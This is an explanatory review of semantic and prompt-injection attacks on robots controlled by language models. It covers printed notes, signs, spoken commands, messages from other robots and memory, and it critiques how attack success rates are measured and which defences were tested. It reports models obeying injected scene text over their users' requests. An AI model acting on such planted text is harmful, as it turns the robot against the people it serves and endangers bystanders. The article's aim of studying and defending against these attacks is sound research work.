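# Semantic attacks on robots: what current tests show, and what real-world validation would require

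## What is a semantic attack on a robot?

A semantic attack on a robot works through the meaning of something the robot takes in, such as a printed note in front of its camera, a spoken phrase, a typed instruction, or a message from another machine. The attacker does not tamper with the sensors or software. Every part can work as intended, and the robot can read the text correctly, yet still do what the attacker wants. These attacks are new because earlier robots could not act on ordinary language, such as the words in a note on a counter.

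In an office kitchen, someone might ask a mobile arm, a robot arm on a wheeled base with a camera, to fetch a mug from the counter. Beside the mug is a printed note with an instruction to take it somewhere else, which the requester doesn't know about. The arm may bring the mug anyway, follow the note, or do something that neither the requester nor the note's author wanted, such as stopping halfway with the mug in its gripper. The outcome depends on the robot's design, and above all on where a language model fits into it.

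### How language models came to run robots

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such machines, divides the history of robots into three generations. The first were industrial arms, which repeated fixed movements in a setting that engineers had arranged around them. The second had mathematical models of their own bodies and surroundings, so they could map a building, plan a path around obstacles and correct their motion on the way. They were reliable, but they could not understand what things are or what people mean, so they could not carry out an open request like "tidy up in here". The present generation fills that gap with foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on very broad collections of data. A large language model (LLM) handles text, while a vision-language model (VLM) handles text and images together.

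The early systems connected a language model to abilities the robot already had. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes SayCan as combining the model's knowledge of language with the robot's "affordances", the actions it could physically perform. A second system, Inner Monologue, let the model track changes in its surroundings and revise the plan when a step failed.

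The VLM planner developed from this work. It receives images and an instruction and writes a plan, which other software carries out by calling ready-made skills such as grasping an object or driving to a point. The plan can be short. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) studied printed notes in a sorting task where the model got one overhead photograph and a command. The model returned a small structured record containing the item to pick, the basket to put it in, a list of steps and a brief reason.

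*RT-2* (2023), which helped to establish the vision-language-action (VLA) model, instead started from vision-language models and trained them further on recordings of robot movement. Each movement was written as text tokens, the units in which such a model reads and writes. A network that could describe a picture of a mug could now also output the motion of an arm towards it. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA model so far.

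For security testers, the main difference between the two designs is that a planner produces a readable plan before the robot moves, and a person or a program can check it. A VLA model turns images and an instruction into movement within one network, so there may be no plan to check. Many current robots contain both. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes a planning model that talks with people and works out multi-step tasks, then hands the motor work to a VLA model. In the kitchen example, the note would reach both models in such a robot, because the VLA model also works from images.

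### The control loop, step by step

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the working cycle of such a robot as a chain:

$$\text{inputs } (u, o_t, m_t) \to \text{estimate } s_t \to \text{reasoning } h_t \to \text{plan } p_t \to \text{action } a_t \to \text{robot } r_{t+1} \to \text{surroundings } x_{t+1}$$

The subscript *t* marks the moment in time. With the mug, the chain runs as follows.

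1. Instruction and images. The request for the mug is *u*. The camera pictures and other sensor readings are *o*, and *m* is whatever the system carries along from before: earlier conversation, stored memories, documents it has looked up. The note enters here, as a few lines of print somewhere in *o*.
2. Estimate of the world, *s*. The system works out which objects are present and where. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* shows this on a kitchen picture: the model marks each requested object with a point in the image, and the robot's 3D sensors turn the point into a position in space.
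3. Plan, *p*, by way of the model's internal reasoning, *h*. Drive to the counter, grasp the mug, drive back, hand it over. If the note hijacks a planner, the change first becomes visible here, as a different destination.
4. Action, *a*. A planner's software calls the grasping skill with a set of coordinates. A VLA model outputs a short run of movement commands.
5. Motion. Controllers convert the action into motor commands that the arm's joints can physically follow. The robot's own state changes (*r*), and so does the kitchen (*x*).
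6. New images. The cameras record the changed kitchen, and the cycle starts again.

In a VLA model, steps 2 and 3 may happen only inside the network, where nobody can read them off.

The last step separates a robot from a chatbot, because each action changes what the robot perceives next. Liu and colleagues point out that this is why a small error early on can grow over a long task. The loop can also make the note more or less effective. As the arm moves closer, the print looks larger, so text that was illegible from the door may be clear at the counter. But the gripper may also cover the note, or the camera may turn away from it. If the robot replans every few seconds, the note has many chances to take effect, but the robot has just as many chances to return to the mug. The attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal as the study defines it, therefore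 depends a good deal on which part of the loop the study ran.

### Four ways in

The most direct route is through the user's instructions, which have the authority to set the robot's tasks. The attacker is either the user or someone who has gained access to the user's keyboard or app. The attacker usually wants to make the robot do something its makers meant it to refuse, which researchers call jailbreaking.

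An attack can also come from a third party while the user is honest. In visual prompt injection, the model treats text in the robot's view as an instruction. The text could be the note on the counter, or a sign, label or screen. Samarakoon and colleagues describe this attack as "physical in delivery but linguistic in mechanism". Liu and colleagues attribute the fault to what they call semantic authority. The robot is right to read the note and register that it is there, but it goes wrong when it treats the text as a command rather than a fact about the kitchen.

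Speech can belong to either case. Some robots accept instructions only by voice, as *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) found with Unitree's Go2 robot dog. But a microphone also picks up visitors and loudspeakers, so unless the system checks who is talking, a stranger's remark arrives through the same channel as the owner's orders.

Messages can also come from other machines. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* advertises several robots that communicate to finish a shared task. Suppose a dishwashing robot reports that the mug on the counter is dirty and belongs in the sink. The planner may receive this as one more line of text, but to handle it properly, the planner has to check which machine sent it, whether that machine is authorized to make the claim, and whether other evidence supports it. Web pages and stored memories raise much the same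 problem. Memory is arguably worse, since a false entry can reappear in later tasks long after the attacker has left.

A filter for malicious language does not solve this problem, because the note about the mug may contain nothing objectionable. The robot cannot ignore all writing either, since it may need a label to tell salt from sugar. Samarakoon and colleagues concede that their own defences might impair such tasks. Designers have to decide what each source of text is allowed to change, which is harder than recognising malicious language.

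### Attacks that work differently

Several other kinds of attack can make the robot put the mug in the wrong place, and surveys often group them with semantic attacks. These attacks differ in what the attacker tampers with.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic attack | The meaning of content that the robot reads correctly | A note directs the mug elsewhere |
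| Adversarial patch | A visual pattern, tuned to mislead a vision model | A sticker makes the model take the mug for a bowl |
| Sensor interference | The raw signal that reaches a sensor | A light beam makes the counter's edge appear in the wrong place |
| Backdoor | The model itself, before delivery | A certain logo on the mug sets off behaviour planted in training |
| Network intrusion | The software and messages that connect the robot's parts | Someone on the wireless network sends the arm false commands |

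Each has its own literature. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of sensor interference: spoofing LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), which can hide obstacles, and spoofing GPS, which can corrupt the robot's estimate of its position. For backdoors, Gong and colleagues cite poisoned copies of VLA models and a doctored package for ROS 2, the widely used software that passes messages between a robot's components.

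The cases overlap. A backdoor can stay inactive until the robot reads a particular word, which to an observer looks just like a note influencing the robot. Liu and colleagues classify attacks by where the attacker first got in. An attack is a backdoor if the harmful behaviour went into the model during training, whatever triggers it later, and semantic if the robot reads real text correctly but gives it too much authority. Their own labels are less clear-cut, since they file the study by Samarakoon and colleagues under both scene text and sensor perception.

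Even without an attacker, a colleague's forgotten reminder about where mugs go could send the arm to the wrong shelf. Feng and colleagues note that security traditionally deals with deliberate acts, and safety with random faults and unintended interactions, but that in robots both kinds of event often lead to the same physical result.

### What the attacker can reach

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or other internals, and can influence the robot only through what it is shown or told. Robey and colleagues distinguish these attacks from white-box attacks, with full access to the system, and gray-box attacks, with partial access, and they tested one system at each level. Huang and colleagues consider white-box attacks the most potent but least practical, since they require something like a malicious insider or a complete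 leak. They consider black-box attacks the most practical and common, though often weaker because the attacker must work by trial and error. Their definition of a black-box attack covers only voice and text commands, while Liu and colleagues also include moving and placing objects. The note on the counter counts as a black-box attack only under the wider definition.

A visitor to the kitchen would usually have only black-box access to the robot's model. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers and is open only to Google's partners, so the visitor could not get the weights even by stealing the robot.

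Black-box attackers differ in how much they can practice. Someone who leaves a note in a kitchen may get one attempt and never learn the result, while someone with an account can question the same planner repeatedly. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reported that Google released the planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 in its public AI Studio in July 2026, while developers had to join a waiting list for the VLA model. Other attackers may have more than black-box access. Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the three models that Samarakoon and colleagues tested, has open weights, so an outsider who knew that a robot ran on it would have white-box access to the model, though not necessarily to the controllers beneath it. Black-box results are therefore best read as a lower bound, since an attacker with more access can do at least as well.

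### Origins and growth of the research

Two demonstrations from 2024 shaped much of the field. In July, *BadRobot* (2024) showed that people could manipulate robots controlled by language models into unsafe physical actions as well as unsafe text. In October, Robey and colleagues presented RoboPAIR, which drew harmful plans or actions from a self-driving model, a wheeled ground robot and the commercially available Go2.

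The literature has grown quickly since. Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack studies up to August 15, 2026: one from 2022, one from 2023, five from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 30 from the first seven and a half months of 2026. Of these, 25 are about VLA models and 14 are about LLMs. Liu and colleagues see a shift from the early question of whether someone can jailbreak a language-model planner towards the robustness of models that output movements directly.

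The 58 are not all semantic attacks. The single entries for 2022 and 2023 both concern network security, and many of the later ones deal with patches and backdoors. The years also need care, because the list dates RoboPAIR to 2025, when it appeared at a conference. Liu and colleagues warn that their counts measure researchers' attention and not the likelihood of an attack. The column on how each study tested its attack needs care too, because it lists the printed-note study by Samarakoon and colleagues under "real robot", although no arm moved in that study and its models answered questions about photographs of a robot's workspace.

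## What does a reported attack success rate count?

Most studies of attacks on robots report their result as one percentage, the number of successes divided by the number of trials. Researchers decide which trials to count and at what point to judge success, which can be anywhere from the model's first answer to the state of the robot's surroundings afterwards. Two studies that both report 80% can therefore have measured quite different things.

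### From a changed answer to a hurt person

Chatbot testers usually judge only the text, counting an attack as successful if the model writes the harmful answer or drops its refusal. For robots, the survey by Liu and colleagues adds four stages: the model accepts the malicious intent, the plan deviates, an executable action results, and a physical consequence follows. For the physical consequence, it is worth recording separately whether the world reached the state the attacker wanted and whether a person or object was harmed.

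Suppose the note on the kitchen counter is an instruction to put the mug in the sink. The model has accepted the goal if, when asked, it answers that it will take the mug there. The plan has changed if its list of steps names the sink as the destination. An executable action results only if the plan calls a skill the robot has, on an object that is present, at coordinates the arm can reach. The attacker's intended state is reached once the mug is in the sink. None of these results determines whether anyone is harmed. The mug may end up in the sink without hurting anyone, and an arm that swings across the counter with hot coffee may scald someone even if the mug never gets there.

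With a VLA model, there is often no plan to read, so a tester may have to skip the first two stages and start with the robot's movements.

Studies also define the attacker's goal differently. *BadWAM* (2026) tested attacks on models that predict both the coming scene and the robot's next action, and measured how many additional task failures the attack caused. By that measure, an arm that stops halfway with the mug in its gripper counts as a successful attack. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule. They fixed the attacker's goal before each trial and did not count random failures or deviations unrelated to that goal as successes.

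### Planning-level and execution-level rates

The survey gives formulas for two of the stages. Written as plain counts over *N* test tasks, the planning-level and execution-level attack success rates are

$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{plan}}}{N}, \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{final}}}{N}.$$

Here $N_{\text{plan}}$ is the number of tasks in which the robot's plan satisfies the attacker's goal, and $N_{\text{final}}$ is the number in which the state of the world satisfies that goal when the task ends.

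Liu, Wang and colleagues, a group that overlaps heavily with the one that wrote the survey, measured both rates in three simulated environments. They left the user's instruction unchanged and altered the planner's written description of its surroundings to include false facts about objects, places or the progress of the task. With the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro as planner, the plan matched the attacker's goal in 99.12% of trials on average, but the final state matched it in only 45.75%. Plans that matched the goal but did not achieve it ran into missing objects, places out of reach, actions the simulator did not offer, or steps whose preconditions did not hold.

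Both rates cover only tasks that the robot completed when nobody attacked it. This filter is sensible, since a tester learns little about the note from a robot that cannot find the mug, but it can exclude most tasks. In VoxPoser, a system for simulated arm movements, the clean success rate was 25.33%, so the E-ASR of 42.11% there applies to about a quarter of the tasks. Both rates also cover only attacks in which the false description has already reached the planner. Liu, Wang and colleagues state that they did not measure how likely an attacker is to get it there.

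### Why the ratio is not a probability

Dividing the average E-ASR by the average P-ASR for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives about 46%. It is tempting to read this as the chance that the robot carries out a changed plan. The survey calls the quotient only "a coarse transfer ratio", and there is a good reason for the caution. Let *P* be the event that the plan matches the attacker's goal and *E* the event that the final state does. Then

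$$\frac{\text{E-ASR}}{\text{P-ASR}} = \Pr(E \mid P) + \frac{\Pr(E \text{ and not } P)}{\Pr(P)}.$$

The first term is the quantity the reader wants. The second comes from trials in which the plan was sound but the robot made a mistake that produced the attacker's intended outcome. This term would be zero for a robot that executed every plan perfectly, but it can be substantial for one that often drops things. If accidents outnumber changed plans, the ratio can exceed 100%.

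Robots often fail when no one is attacking them. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) measured the gap between how well a model decides and how well it executes, over 210 simulated episodes. When the model could move objects directly, without the arm, its average success rate was 76.2%. When it had to use the arm, the rate was 22.5% in a set-up called RoboProbe and 59.2% in Auriga, the report's own system.

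Most such failures work against the attacker, since an arm that cannot deliver a mug to a colleague will probably not deliver it to the sink either. A low E-ASR can therefore be a sign that the robot is clumsy. Clumsiness is poor protection, because the same note would probably succeed more often with the same model if the maker replaced a RoboProbe-like set-up with an Auriga-like one.

The ratio of execution-level to planning-level success can also rank an attack that rarely works above one that works more often. With GPT-5.6-luna as planner in AI2-THOR, a household simulator, a plainly worded injected command succeeded 6.67% of the time at both levels, a ratio of 100%. The researchers' own attack succeeded 47.62% of the time at the planning level and 34.29% at the execution level, a ratio of 72%.

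Those low figures are also oddly similar. All five comparison attacks scored either 5.71% or 6.67% on both measures, although they work in different ways. Perhaps the attacker's goal came about in a few tasks whatever text the planner received. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran a control with harmless text of similar length and style, which could have settled this. But for that control, their results tables give only the rate at which the robot completed its proper task, not the rate at which the attacker's goal came about.

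### A hundred mugs

An invented example shows how much the counts can differ between stages. Suppose a tester runs the kitchen errand 100 times with the note on the counter.

| What the tester checks | Trials out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|
| The plan sends the mug to the sink | 80 |
| The changed plan yields a valid action | 60 |
| The mug ends up in the sink | 30 |
| The arm makes a harmful contact | 3 |

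A researcher could honestly report the P-ASR (80%), the E-ASR (30%) or the ratio of E-ASR to P-ASR (37.5%) as the attack success rate. Suppose that in 2 of the 30 completed trials, the plan was correct but the arm dropped the mug into the sink as it passed. Then 28 of the 80 changed plans ended as the attacker intended, which is 35% rather than 37.5%.

That still doesn't show how much difference the note made. To measure that, the tester needs a matched control, a second run of 100 errands with a harmless note in the same place. If the mug lands in the sink 10 times in the control, the attack added 20 percentage points. The figure is lower than 28 because some of the mugs would have ended up in the sink by accident anyway.

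The three harmful contacts need not be among the 30 completed trials. In two of them, for example, the arm may have set off for the sink, hit a kettle and stopped, and E-ASR would record both trials as failures of the attack. The count also doesn't measure severity, since three contacts could mean three chipped saucers or three scalded hands. If the control run produced one contact, the tester couldn't be confident that the note caused the three, because telling 3 in 100 from 1 in 100 takes many more trials than the tester ran.

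### CHAI and the car in the corridor

The gap between stages matters when reading published results. In *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied visual prompt injection with signs against two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5. Their attacker has black-box access, but he has plenty of chances to query the model in advance and knows the standing instructions that the robot's makers gave it.

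They tested three applications on still images:

- A drone has to make an emergency landing and asks the model which of two rooftops is safer. One is empty and the other is crowded, and the attacker's sign is on the crowded one.
- DriveLM, a driving system, puts a series of questions about six camera pictures to the model and obtains an action such as braking. In one scene, pedestrians are crossing in front of a stationary car.
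- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, searches for a missing police car. The model has to confirm which vehicle fits the description, and the attacker has marked a decoy.

The driving images are photographs of real streets, and the images for both drone tasks come from a simulator. In all three applications, software added the signs to the images.

A trial counts as a success if the model gives the answer the attacker wants. In the paper's notation, with the comparison written out,

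$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\mathbb{I}\big[\,f(p, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^t\,\big],$$

where $I_i$ is one of $n_t$ images, $g$ adds a sign with properties $\pi$, $p$ is the text prompt, $f$ is the model and $y_i^t$ is the attacker's target answer. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. No vehicle appears anywhere in the formula.

The researchers tuned their signs on one set of images and scored them on a second, held-out set. The held-out score matters because an attacker seldom knows exactly what the camera will see. When the researchers tuned a separate sign to each landing scene, GPT-4o chose the crowded roof in 84.35% of trials on those same scenes, compared with 72.75% for a sign built to work across scenes. On new scenes, the rate fell to 48.44% for the scene-specific signs but only to 71.38% for the general sign. A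 study that reported only the scenes used for tuning would have ranked the scene-specific signs higher, which is the wrong order for most practical purposes.

The physical test used a small robotic car with a camera in front. A second car blocked its way, so the correct answer was to stop. The attacker wanted the model to answer that the car should keep going. The printed sign was either on a vehicle or off to the side. The table gives the paper's rates for the held-out images and for the car, with the no-attack rate subtracted from each.

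| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | Difference | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.00% | 71.38% | 71.38 | 21.88% | 52.22% | 30.34 |
| CloudTrack | 0.00% | 91.00% | 91.00 | 15.00% | 66.50% | 51.50 |
| DriveLM | 2.08% | 81.92% | 79.84 | 33.08% | 51.25% | 18.17 |
| Robotic car, sign on a vehicle | 4.28% | 87.76% | 83.48 | 17.40% | 54.29% | 36.89 |
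| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4.28% | 92.50% | 88.22 | 17.40% | 42.14% | 24.74 |

A model may give the attacker's desired answer even when no sign is present. Subtracting the rate at which this happens changes little for GPT-4o, and the effect of the attack is still very large. The subtraction matters more for InternVL. On the driving pictures, InternVL gave the desired answer in about half of the trials with a sign, but also in a third of the trials without one.

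The landing task offers only two roofs, so a sign that merely confused the model into guessing would produce a success rate of about 50%. InternVL's 52.22% on new scenes and GPT-4o's 48.44% with single-view signs are both consistent with guessing. Confusion is also dangerous in a landing drone, but it is a different fault from obeying the sign and may need a different remedy. Testing a sign with harmless text in the same place would distinguish the two explanations.

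The car test also lacked that control. For the no-attack photographs, Burbano and colleagues removed the objects that had carried the signs, so the two conditions differ in the object as well as the text. It is hard to believe that an object without text caused GPT-4o's jump from 4.28% to about 90%, but it is less clear for InternVL's smaller shifts.

Burbano and colleagues write that an attack on the car succeeds if the command "causes the victim to move forward and collide". To evaluate the attack, they took photographs with and without it, varying the lighting, the position of the car in front and the place of the sign. Their general formula for the success rate counts model outputs, so the 87.76% is the share of photographs to which GPT-4o gave the wrong answer. They report no count of collisions for the car.

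The public account made it even less clear what the rate counts. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* described a small car "driving autonomously" in the corridors of a university building and listed "crashing into another vehicle" among the unsafe decisions that the attacks caused. The car may well have driven, and it may have crashed. But nobody measured a crash rate, and a reader who sees that description next to a rate of about 90% is likely to mistake the 90% for one.

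The photographs are still informative because they include poor light and real lens distortion, which software-made images tend to lack. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that going forward could cause a collision, but recommended going forward because of the sign. So the model had detected the danger but gave the sign's text too much weight.

Burbano and colleagues also tested the landing task in closed loop, using the drone simulator AirSim, and the sign diverted the drone in 92% of runs. This is their only rate that measures an outcome in an environment, though a simulated one, and it weakens the argument that the attack works only on a fixed image. It is weaker evidence than a free flight would provide, because the simulator replayed a flight path, so the drone's own control probably had little chance to affect the result. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs, and 92%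 of 25 flights would be much weaker evidence than 92% of 1,000.

### Whether two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides useful terms for describing the trouble with the car. The paper is about chatbot jailbreaks, but its argument also applies to robots. It treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which researchers have to define before the estimate means anything. The definition consists of a criterion for success, a range of goals the attacker might have, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The judge, the procedure that marks each trial as a success or a failure, is separate from this definition.

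For the car, the stated criterion was a collision, but the judge compared the model's answer with a target answer. The judge may have made that comparison accurately, but a precise procedure can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly test that counts a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus".

A reported attack success rate can be used to support three kinds of claim. "The model gave the wrong answer on 88% of these photographs" is descriptive, and is true if the count is right. "It would do so on about 88% of similar photographs" is inferential, and whether it holds depends on how the researchers chose the photographs. "Robots that use this model are unsafe" is evaluative. Supporting it requires the first two claims and a reason to think that answers to photographs are a good indicator of safety.

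Their medical example shows the problem with comparing rates from different studies. Nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. The 92.50% for the car counts the model's answers, while the 45.75% of Liu, Wang and colleagues counts final states in a simulator, so the two rates don't show that signs are twice as dangerous as false descriptions of the surroundings. If anything, the car's figure should be compared with the 99.12%, though the tasks, models and attackers differ there too. Like the car test, the printed-note sorting study scored the model's answers to photographs.

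A rate also depends on how many attempts make up a trial. Suppose a sign works one time in ten. If a study allows ten independent attempts per scene and counts a success when any of them works, its reported success rate will be about 65%. Both figures are correct, but 10% is the relevant one for a stranger who leaves a single sign, and 65% for someone who can see the result and try again.

### Is one success enough?

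Many security researchers would find this worry about rates irrelevant, because one successful attack is enough to show that a system is insecure. Herley (2016) writes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse". A single note that diverts the mug refutes the claim that the kitchen robot ignores written instructions, but even a thousand harmless notes would not prove that the robot is secure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) likewise argues, following the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, that security claims should develop through counterexamples.

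The argument is stronger for attacks than for ordinary faults, because an attacker can choose the place, light and moment rather than sampling scenes at random, and can return the next day. If the note stays up for 50 independent errands, even the invented 3% rate of harmful contact gives about a 78% chance of at least one such contact. In the university's account, Burbano concluded that the attack works in the physical world, "so it could be a real threat", and that defences are needed.

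This is right as far as it goes. The photographs of the car are enough evidence for a designer to decide that text in the scene should not be allowed to override the user's request, and it would be unreasonable to wait for a crash statistic first.

A single success shows only that an attack can work at the stage where it occurred. A wrong answer to a photograph proves that a sign can change the model's answer, but not that it can crash the car, because the test did not include the speed limits, stop functions and other safeguards that might prevent a crash. Showing that a sign can cause a crash would require a crash, though one would be enough.

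A test must also show that the attack caused the outcome. If a robot arm fails at many of its tasks without being attacked, a single mug that ends up in the sink during an attack may be an accident. A good demonstration therefore compares an attacked run with an unattacked one and aims for an outcome that would rarely happen by chance. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this with a humanoid robot that had to walk a set route and return to its starting point. The robot completed the route when nobody interfered. When the researchers altered the planner's description of the scene, the robot left the route midway and headed for a computer, as they had intended.

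That is unlikely to have happened by accident. However, the planner received no images from the robot's cameras, so the researchers wrote the scene description themselves. They showed that a false description can send a real robot the wrong way, but they left it to future work to test whether an outsider could get the robot to form such a description.

Measuring how often an attack succeeds requires repeated trials under stated conditions, and no number of such demonstrations can replace them. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often people would attempt the attack, which no laboratory can measure.

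Demonstrating an attack doesn't show how severe the harm would be unless someone measures it. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on the robot's pose, the kind of contact and the material it touches, so a changed plan is a poor guide to severity. For example, "Take the mug to the sink" is the same plan whether the mug is empty or full of boiling water, and whether or not someone's hand is in the way. A plan can also be exactly what the user wanted and still end in a collision.

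In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley points out that if nobody can ever show a system to be secure, nobody can ever show that a given precaution is unnecessary. If a consultant insists that every kitchen robot needs a particular text filter, no number of uneventful errands without the filter will refute him, since the attack may still come tomorrow. Demonstrations can therefore only lengthen the list of precautions. To decide which precautions are worth the money and the lost performance, a robot's owner needs to know how often attacks happen and how severe they are, which the one-success argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

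### Which evidence supports which claim

| Evidence | Example | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers to images | The car photographs of Burbano and colleagues | Text in view can change the model's decision, at a known rate on images of that kind | Whether the robot would act on the decision |
| Plans from a running planner | The P-ASR of Liu, Wang and colleagues | The planner passes on the attacker's plan | Whether the robot can complete it |
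| Final states in a closed-loop simulator | Their E-ASR | The attacker's outcome can survive the simulator's constraints | The rate on a real robot |
| One physical run with an unattacked counterpart | Their humanoid | The attack is possible on that robot, from the stage where the test began | Frequency and severity |
| Repeated physical runs with matched controls | No study above | How often the attack works under those conditions | How often anyone would try it |
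| Recorded contacts, forces and damage | No study above | How bad the result is in the cases tested | Other rooms, loads and people |

The last row is empty partly because researchers have good reasons not to fill it. *BadWAM* did not test its attack on physical robots because the evaluation deliberately searches for commands that make a task fail, and no one could set limits in advance on what those commands would do.

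## Which tasks have been tested, and what do they leave out?

Tests of semantic attacks on robots mostly use small tasks. The robot sorts objects into containers, moves a single item, follows a short route, or makes one driving decision, such as whether to stop or go in the car test by Burbano and colleagues.

Small tasks are easier to repeat and score. An experimenter can lay out the same objects a hundred times, and each result is clear because the banana is either in the blue basket or it isn't. The robot must also be able to complete the task when it isn't under attack, and each added step makes that less likely. But a small task leaves few ways to go wrong, so an attack success rate from fruit sorting covers only the mistakes possible in that task.

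### Plastic fruit and printed notes

Samarakoon and colleagues used one sorting task in their study of printed notes. A red, a green and a blue basket stood on a table, with plastic fruit and vegetables around them and a camera overhead. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green and everything else in the red. The correct answer was always to pick a fruit and put it in the blue basket. A paper note lay in the same spot below the baskets each time.

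The researchers tested three models with three table layouts, three wordings of the operator's command and 21 notes. Twenty of the notes were attacks, and one was a neutral control with a friendly greeting. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 evaluations (3 × 3 × 3 × 21 × 10). All ten runs used the same photograph and text, at the setting that makes the model's answers least random. Each model was therefore asked only 189 different questions, based on 63 photographs of one table.

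An attack succeeded if the item and basket in the model's answer matched the note's aim.

| Operator's command | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the basket | 19.2% | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Names the item and the basket | 30.0% | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| States the whole sorting rule | 31.8% | 41.2% | 7.0% |
| All three commands | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

With the neutral note, the rate was 0.0% for all three models. This matched control, which the car test lacked, shows that the content of the attack notes changed the answers, not just the presence of a written note.

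Changing only the operator's wording nearly doubled Gemini's rate, from 21.3% to 41.2%, and the fullest command did worst. About half of the increase came from five notes that proposed a different sorting rule. These notes worked in 38.0% of trials when the command stated the rule, but never when it simply named a basket. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that an explicit rule gives a note something to overwrite. That is plausible, but the longer command also left the model to work out the right basket, and the study can't separate the two effects.

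The overall success rates also depend on which notes the researchers wrote. Five of the 20 notes read like ordinary labels and never succeeded with any model. Excluding them would raise Gemini's overall rate from 29.4% to 39.2%.

The models had to give a brief reason for each answer, and that reason mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. In those attacks, then, the models had usually read the note and deferred to it. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention and write that whenever Qwen mentioned a note, it complied. But by their own counts, Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in about 345 trials, or 20.2% of its failed attacks, and complied in only 90. This matters because a larger or better-placed note might overcome inattention but wouldn't necessarily overcome a tendency to reject such notes.

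All of these are planning-level successes. The laboratory's Kinova arm defined the workspace in the photographs, but the models' answers never went to it.

### Why masking all text looks perfect

Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three defences against the same notes. The first added a line to the model's standing instructions telling it to ignore text in the scene. The second sent the finished plan back to the same model in a separate query to check it against the operator's command. The third used software to find and paint over any text in the photograph before the model received it.

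| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Extra instruction | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text masking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Masking text stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, and none of the defences made the models worse at sorting. But the baskets differ in colour and the fruit in shape, so a model can sort the fruit just as well without seeing any text.

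A robot that ignored all text could not use labels to tell salt from sugar, or one medicine from another. But text in view may be either useful information or an attacker's instruction, a difficulty that *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls "trust boundary confusion".

Experimenters could easily change the sorting task to measure how much masking harms normal performance. They would only have to replace the coloured baskets with identical ones that carry printed labels, then report the clean success rate with masking on. That rate would probably fall to chance. The success rate might also drop with the extra instruction, which tells the model to ignore text that the operator may need it to use.

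### Routes into the robot that few studies cover

The coverage counts in the survey by Liu and colleagues show which routes attract research. A study can appear in several rows.

| Part of the system | Attack studies, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 |
| The user's instructions | 15 |
| Text and other meaningful objects in the scene | 10 |
| Communication between robots | 4 |
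| Memory and other stored context | 2 |

The 29 studies include work on adversarial patches and sensor interference, so fewer than 29 cover semantic attacks through the camera. Liu and colleagues attribute the large number of studies on perception partly to how easy it is to build quantitative tests for it. Fruit sorting also appeals to researchers because it is easy to test quantitatively.

Of the two studies in the last row, one planted malicious examples in the material a model receives as guidance, and the other fed an agent untrusted content through text and images. As the survey describes them, neither tracked a false memory from one task to another. Liu and colleagues expect this route of attack to become more important as robots gain lasting memory.

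A test of a false memory would need at least two tasks. On Monday, the kitchen robot would read the note about the mug and perhaps store a general rule about where mugs go. On Thursday, with the note gone, someone would ask it for a mug. A still-image test can't detect this attack because every trial starts with no memory of the previous one.

Tests of communication between robots need more machines. The survey lists three of its four studies of this attack route as simulations. A test should measure whether one robot accepts a false message, how many others act on it, and how long they take to recover, since a planner that relies on messages from other robots can pass the error on.

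Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested prompt injection through several of a robot's sensor inputs, with five language models and 100 runs of each attack variant on a system built with ROS 2. According to the survey, the inputs included text seen by the camera, transcribed speech and data derived from LiDAR. Testing them all on one system makes it possible to compare attack routes, which separate studies with different robots and goals don't allow.

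### When the harm is that the robot stops

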